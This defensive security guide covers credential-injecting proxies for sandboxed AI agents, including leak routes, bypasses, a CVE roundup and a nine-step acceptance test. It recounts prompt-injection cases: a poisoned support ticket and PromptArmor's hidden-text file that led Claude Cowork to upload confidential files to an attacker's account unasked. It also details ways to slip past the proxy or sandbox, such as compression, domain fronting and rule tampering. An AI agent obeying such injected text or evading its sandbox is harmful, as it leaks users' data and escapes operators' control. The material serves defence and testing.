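The program that starts the sandbox should supply the first three fields, because the agent could falsify them. The size of the request is also useful, because a 60,000-byte description for a rounding fix is worth checking.

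Logging full request bodies would show what left the company, but it would also create another store of confidential material. The demonstration version of Tuskira's gateway keeps the text of model requests and replies, up to 1 MiB each, until the operator turns this off. That text includes whatever code and prompts the agents send. For pull requests, the proxy can record only a hash of the body, because GitHub already keeps the text.

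Thakker suggests rehearsing a quiet data theft in which an attacker plants instructions in a support ticket. The agent that reads the ticket spends the next week slipping other customers' records into its replies to the attacker, a few at a time. The team first sees a customer's complaint, then an odd pattern in the logs, then the ticket. At each stage, they have to work out whether they can tie the activity to one agent and whether they can stop it without shutting down support. If the agents share a credential, revoking it would stop them all. The attacker may also have had the agent write instructions into its memory or a shared configuration file, which the next session would read. In that case, the team has to clean everything the agent could write to, as well as revoke its credentials.

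## How secrets leak or the proxy is bypassed, and how to test for it

The proxy's rules on requests work only if the credential stays in the proxy and the agent's traffic goes through it. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing, because the coding agent keeps opening pull requests. The credential can leak through a response or a request to the wrong host, the agent can reach a service without going through the proxy, or an attacker can compromise the proxy.

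### When the secret comes back

A service that receives the GitHub token can send it back. Some debugging endpoints and error pages return a copy of every header they received, so the agent sees the token in the response. The sign of this leak is the token's value in a response, the agent's transcript or a log the agent uploads.

Varlock's proxy tries to prevent this by scrubbing, which means replacing the real value with the placeholder in each response. Varlock acknowledges that the proxy looks only for exact matches, and only in uncompressed text responses of up to 2 MB. Hostile code in the sandbox can use the `Accept-Encoding` header to request a compressed response, which the proxy won't scan.

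An exact match also misses any copy that the service has changed. This table uses an invented key, `k7/Qm+2x`:

| How the service returns the key | Text in the response | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | `k7/Qm+2x` | Found |
| In JSON with escaped slashes | `k7\/Qm+2x` | Missed |
| Encoded for a URL | `k7%2FQm%2B2x` | Missed |
| In base64 | `azcvUW0rMng=` | Missed |
| Cut short | `k7/Qm` | Missed |

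A better scrubber could search for more forms, but no list would be complete. Base64 alone produces three versions of the same key, because it encodes three bytes at a time and the result depends on how many characters come before the key.

Varlock therefore treats scrubbing as an extra layer and advises operators to send a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it. The proxy in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, doesn't scrub response content at all, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. The remedy for both products is to limit each credential to exact hosts and, where possible, to paths that don't echo headers. An operator who also wants scrubbing can have the proxy overwrite `Accept-Encoding`, so that the service is less likely to compress its reply.

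In the running example, this applies only to the model API key and the GitHub token, because the other two services never receive the secret itself.

Placeholder substitution can also put a secret into something the service stores. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* describes an agent that authenticates to the search service Tavily with a key in the request body, so OpenShell replaces the placeholder there. If an operator also turned on body substitution for GitHub, a hijacked agent could write the placeholder in a pull request's description, and GitHub would publish the real token. OpenShell can replace placeholders in URL paths and query strings as well as headers. URLs carry a similar risk because services often repeat them in replies, for example in the link to the next page of results. The operator should allow substitution only where each service expects its credential.

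### Credentials sent to the wrong host

A loose host rule can send a secret to the wrong recipient. For example, `*.example.com` covers every subdomain, including a forgotten test server that logs request headers.

NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, whose sample logs date from May 2026, lists a gap of this kind as unfinished work. A provider's settings name the hosts its credential is for, and OpenShell uses these settings to decide where the sandbox may connect, but not yet to restrict which requests can receive the credential. So if the coding agent can reach both GitHub and an internal package mirror, and the proxy decrypts traffic to both, code in the sandbox could presumably send the GitHub placeholder to the mirror, and the proxy would replace it with the real token. Anyone who can read the mirror's request logs would then have the token. A later version may have closed the gap, and an operator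 can check by trying the same thing with a dummy credential.

Other software that attaches credentials has had the same fault, although none of these programs is an injecting proxy:

- Coder makes development environments. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republished a July 2026 advisory about its command-line tool, which put the user's real session token into a web address without checking the host.
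- Kandhare (2026), in *CVE-2026-67425*, reports that the Python package flyto-core attached the operator's model API key to requests for any address the caller supplied.
- Crawl4AI, a web crawler, let callers redirect its model requests to their own servers without logging in, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56259* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute.
- In the agent OpenClaw, a settings file in the workspace could change which servers its chat connectors used. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.22* classes this as a confused deputy.

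The OpenClaw flaw is the closest to the running example, because the coding agent works in a repository and anyone whose branch it checks out can add a file. The settings that control where credentials go must be stored where neither the agent nor files in the repository can change them.

Redirects are easier to overlook. A permitted service can redirect a request to another host, and a proxy that follows the redirect itself may send the credential there. HTTP libraries give only partial protection. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, Go's standard client drops the `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to a different host but keeps custom headers, which exposed a private key in a program called Kerberos Agent. In the example, a proxy that relied on Go's client to follow redirects could protect GitHub's token, which goes in `Authorization`, but leak the model API key, which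 goes in `x-api-key`. The agent platform AutoGPT leaked credential headers this way until version 0.6.1, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-31491*.

The proxy should return redirects to the sandbox without following them. The client in the sandbox then makes a new request, and the proxy checks the new host against its rules. The log has to record the host that actually received the credential, which may not be the one the agent requested, so that someone reading it can spot a mistake.

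### Connections that skip the proxy

According to Varlock, a program that bypasses the proxy and connects to a service directly doesn't get a working secret. It can still upload the source code or use any other credential it has found. Varlock's default mode also lets the agent connect to any host that has no rule, so an operator who wants to contain the agent has to choose the strict mode and add a sandbox. An operator can detect a bypass by looking for connections in the network's log that have no matching entry in the proxy's log.

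Pluto Security tested whether code running in the sandbox of Anthropic's Managed Agents could bypass the proxy. From inside the sandbox, it removed the proxy variables, opened raw connections to public addresses and tried the cloud metadata address. Every attempt failed. The container had no DNS server, a firewall blocked direct connections, and the proxy required a signed token with each request. But the default setting allows connections to the whole internet, so customers get the full benefit only if they choose limited networking. Even then, the sandbox may reach some of Anthropic's own hosts that the customer didn't list.

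A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can also misidentify the destination. Anthropic warns that its default sandbox proxy relies on the hostname the client supplies. In domain fronting, the client names a permitted site when it opens the connection, then requests a different site inside the encrypted traffic. This works if one hosting network serves both sites and doesn't compare the names. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare them itself. Leaving permitted connections encrypted hides their contents from the proxy but allows domain fronting, so it is best kept for hosts the company runs itself.

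Docker's *Security model* explains that a local MCP server registered with its sandboxes runs outside the virtual machine, with the permissions of the host. A file-reading tool of this kind may therefore be able to open the developer's real `~/.aws/credentials` and return the contents to the coding agent. An operator should give such a tool narrow permissions of its own or run it inside the sandbox.

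### Secrets left within reach

Moving four credentials to a proxy does nothing about a fifth. This table lists common leftovers.

| What remains | How to notice it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for services the proxy can't handle | Cloud keys appear in the output of `env` | Remove them, or use a signing proxy |
| Refresh tokens | A tool's settings folder contains one | Let the proxy refresh tokens |
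| Mounted configuration files | A search of mounted folders finds a credential | Mount only the files the job needs |
| Cloud metadata | `169.254.169.254` answers from the sandbox | Block the address at the network as well as the proxy |
| Secrets in the system prompt | The agent can repeat them | Move them to the vault or proxy |
| Secrets in the repository's history | A secret scanner finds them | Revoke them, because deleting the file leaves the old version |

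Hermes is an example of the first row. Its proxy can't sign requests for Amazon or create tokens from Google's service account files. Nous Research says that if those credentials are present, they stay in the sandbox. The set-up program warns about them but starts the proxy anyway. Many developers have such keys on their laptops for unrelated work, so the warning is easy to dismiss.

OpenShell sensibly keeps the refresh token in its gateway and makes only the access tokens available for injection. A running sandbox also rejects expired credentials.

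NVIDIA's pages are inconsistent about which credentials OpenShell gives the agent. *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (June 2026) says that the agent never has the real key for model calls, but that other providers inject environment variables into the sandbox. The earlier *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* says that the agent receives "the credentials as environment variables". A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenShell protects only model calls and leaves the real GitHub token in `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

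The technical pages *Providers* and *Providers v2*, however, say that the variables contain placeholders for every provider's credentials, and that the proxy puts in the real values when a request leaves. These pages are more credible than the promotional ones because they describe the mechanism in detail, including how it fails. If the proxy finds a placeholder it can't replace, it rejects the request with a 500 error. If the operator hasn't configured it to decrypt traffic to the destination host, it can't detect the placeholder and forwards it unchanged. OpenShell is therefore designed to protect more than model calls, and running `printenv GITHUB_TOKEN` in a sandbox will show whether a particular installation does.

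That check is worth making because real values have reached a related NVIDIA sandbox by mistake. NemoClaw, which runs ready-made agents inside OpenShell, left some of the host's environment variables readable in versions before 0.0.18. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24222*, injected text could make the agent read them and send them out. OffSeq reports no confirmed patch, but Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *SB2026050644* (6 May 2026) lists one as available.

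The agent can also find credentials that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's research agents did in a public dataset. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* cites an estimate by the security company GitGuardian that developers pushed about 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets to public GitHub in 2025, and that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. Docker and GitGuardian both sell protection against such leaks. If an agent tries a found credential through the proxy, the attempt shows up as a request with an unfamiliar key where the placeholder should be.

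### An attacker's key at a permitted host

An unfamiliar key can do harm even if it gives no access to the company's accounts. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of its desktop agent Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed how to steal a user's files through Anthropic's API. Willison (2026) linked to the report in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January.

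PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the demonstration. A user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a Word file that appears to contain instructions for analysing them. The Word file also contains hidden instructions, in white 1-point type on a white background, for Claude to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's API key. Claude does so without asking the user. The attacker then opens that file from their own account and finds financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

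PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a test with a different document. PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged but did not fix it.

Cowork's network filter worked as intended. It found `api.anthropic.com` on its list of allowed hosts and let the request through. Anthropic concluded that allowing a host also allows everything a caller can do there, including uploads to a stranger's account.

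A proxy that overwrites the credential header would have prevented this theft, because the file would have gone to the user's own account, where the attacker couldn't read it. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would have forwarded the attacker's key. The proxy also has to overwrite credentials everywhere the service accepts them. Nous Research's list for Anthropic's API includes both `x-api-key` and `Authorization`, so a proxy that overwrites only one might still let the attacker's key through in the other.

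Anthropic's fix is a new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that rejects any request without the session token issued to that machine. Rejecting the request gives a clearer warning than silently overwriting the credential, because an agent has almost no legitimate reason to use somebody else's key. An operator who prefers to overwrite should at least log a hash of each discarded credential.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other client's. This places the proxy closer to the code it restricts, so a program that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with it.

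Overwriting wouldn't help if the company's own credential gave access to a place the attacker can read, such as a public repository, so the proxy still needs narrow rules.

### When the proxy itself fails

A break-in at a proxy can expose every secret it holds. LiteLLM, a gateway that stores keys for several model providers, had a flaw in the code that checks a caller's key. According to the security site infosecge, an attacker could obtain the stored credentials with a single request, without logging in, and the first attack came 36 hours after the advisory was indexed. GitLab's database also lists a critical flaw, rated 9.6 on the standard ten-point severity scale, in vault-secrets-webhook, a Kubernetes component that supplies programs with secrets. Operators of such software need to be able to update it within a day or so.

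NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in OpenShell on 25 August 2026. The next day, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encouraged administrators to install updates. The flaws affected different parts of the system:

| Part of OpenShell | Possible result | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for model calls | Attacker reads or changes data | Not given |
| Rules on request paths | Attacker bypasses the rules | 8.5 |
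| Sandbox | Code escapes from it | 9.9 |
| Interface that creates sandboxes | Attacker runs code and gains privileges | 9.9 |

The details come from NVD's *CVE-2026-65085 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, and from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) and *CVE-2026-65083* (2026), two notices from Croatia's national response team. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) covers the sandbox escape and lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected.

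The flaw in the path rules is a risk for any proxy that limits requests by path. The proxy checks the path against its rules, and the service then interprets the same path. If they interpret it differently, for example because it contains `..` or an encoded slash, the proxy can approve one action and the service can perform another. The proxy should reduce the path to a standard form, check that form and forward exactly what it checked. Unusual paths in the log are a sign that somebody is looking for one that the proxy and the service interpret differently.

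Anthropic found that the proxy its engineers had written for its own products failed, while widely used components such as the virtual machine software did not. This is only one company's experience, but it is a good reason to choose a proxy that other people have attacked and repaired over one written quickly.

A proxy's security depends on where it runs as well as on its code. Varlock's proxy runs on the developer's machine under the same user account as the agent. Without a sandbox, the agent could start a process that the proxy doesn't supervise and use it to fetch the secrets from Varlock's source. The agent could also change the proxy's rules, disguise itself and make the proxy reload them, although Varlock refuses to reload them when it recognises the agent. Hermes runs its proxy outside the sandbox, but another process under the same account on the host could read the real keys from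 the proxy's memory.

The *Security Model* in the documentation for Claw Patrol, another injecting proxy, lists what a hostile agent must not be able to do: read the credentials, use another agent's credentials, read the proxy's stored state, modify its program, call its management API or open its dashboard. An operator can try each of these from inside the sandbox. Any management request from the sandbox's address is a reason to investigate.

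### Infisical's claim

Infisical (2026), which sells secrets management, made a much stronger claim when it launched its proxy, Agent Vault, on 22 April. In its press release, it said the agent doesn't know the proxy exists, so a compromised agent has "no surface to reason about, probe, or attempt to circumvent".

According to Infisical's launch post, *Agent Vault*, the operator puts the proxy's address and the agent's own token in the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable. Any code that prints its environment can read both. The post also says that the agent can bypass the proxy by unsetting the variable, so the operator has to block every other route out of the sandbox.

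Hiding the variable wouldn't make the claim true, because an intercepting proxy's substitute certificates would still reveal its presence. Code in the sandbox can also send the proxy malformed requests or look for its management interface. The flaws in LiteLLM and OpenShell show that such software can contain mistakes that an attacker could find.

The narrower claim that a hijacked agent can't read the secrets is reasonable as long as the network is closed and the proxy has no serious flaw. The press release also says that Agent Vault is a research preview and isn't ready for production. Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, which introduced the commercial successor in July, recommends running the proxy on a separate machine in production. The new proxy fetches secrets from a separate store because Infisical decided that combining the two had been a mistake. An attacker who takes over the proxy can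 still fetch any secret the proxy is allowed to, so each proxy should have access only to the secrets its own agents need.

Hiding the proxy from the agent has little value, and an agent that knows it can use GitHub without a token has less reason to look for one.

### An acceptance test

The operator can test the whole setup with a dummy credential before using any real ones. The test needs a server that has two hostnames, A and B, and records the headers it receives. The proxy's rules allow requests to both hostnames but let only A receive the dummy. Both hostnames need publicly trusted certificates, because some proxies, including Varlock's, refuse to send a secret to a host without one.

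The dummy credential should be a unique string, such as `MARK-5d1e80b7c3`, that works only on the test server. The operator stores it in the proxy like a real credential, then opens a shell in the sandbox under the agent's user account. Asking the agent to run the test is less reliable, because a refusal by the model could look like a pass. Pluto Security saw the model refuse injected instructions during its own tests.

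This search covers the obvious places:

```
read -rs M     # paste the marker here, so no file contains it
env | grep -F "$M"
grep -rasF "$M" /home /workspace /etc /tmp /run
cat /proc/[0-9]*/environ 2>/dev/null | tr '\0' '\n' | grep -F "$M"
```

The folder names will vary. The full test has nine steps.

| Step | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant the dummy | Send a request with the placeholder to A | A receives the dummy and not the placeholder |
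| 2. Search the sandbox | Run the search above, then a secret scanner on the repository's history and mounted files | Neither finds the marker or any other working credential |
| 3. Try an unlisted host | Request it through the proxy, then directly by name and by IP address. Try the metadata address too | The proxy refuses and logs the first request, and the others can't connect |
| 4. Try the wrong host | Send the placeholder to B, then have A redirect a request to B | B never receives the dummy |
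| 5. Use a foreign key | Send A a different dummy in each header it accepts | A never receives the foreign key |
| 6. Ask for an echo | Have A return its headers as plain text, compressed, in base64, and in a response over 2 MB | The marker can't be recovered from any response |
| 7. Cut the proxy | Stop it, repeat step 1, then start a new sandbox | The request fails, and the new sandbox either doesn't start or has no real credentials |
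| 8. Revoke the dummy | Revoke it on the test server and delete it from the secret store | A rejects the next request, and the proxy stops sending the dummy within the agreed time |
| 9. Trace one call | Send A a request with a unique path and find it in the logs | The logs identify the sandbox, person, ticket and credential, and don't contain the marker |

In step 3, the operator should look at the final response, because some proxies accept the tunnel before they refuse the request. The direct attempts should use `curl --noproxy '*'`, which ignores the proxy variables.

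Many proxies will fail step 6. Varlock's should pass for a short plain-text reply and fail for the other three. The operator can still use a proxy that fails this step if the real services don't echo credentials, and can check this with a second dummy in each service's format. GitHub, for example, will reject a false token, and its error message shouldn't repeat the token. A proxy that fails step 4 or 5 isn't ready for a real credential, because the proxy itself is sending a secret to the wrong host or letting in an attacker's key.

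Step 7 can reveal a forgotten fallback, such as the Hermes setting that puts real keys in the sandbox when the proxy is down. In step 8, the server should reject a revoked credential immediately, but the proxy may keep sending a cached copy. If the limit were five minutes, for example, Docker's default 55-minute cache would fail.

Step 9 is best done by starting with the test server's log and working back to the person, as an investigator would after a complaint. Hermes creates `audit.log`, but in the current version this file stays empty and the requests appear in `iron-proxy.log`. A monitoring system that watches only `audit.log` would miss all of the agent's requests.

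The operator should repeat the test whenever the proxy, its rules or the sandbox image changes. A single environment variable added to the image can put a real key back in the sandbox, and the coding agent would work just as well as before.
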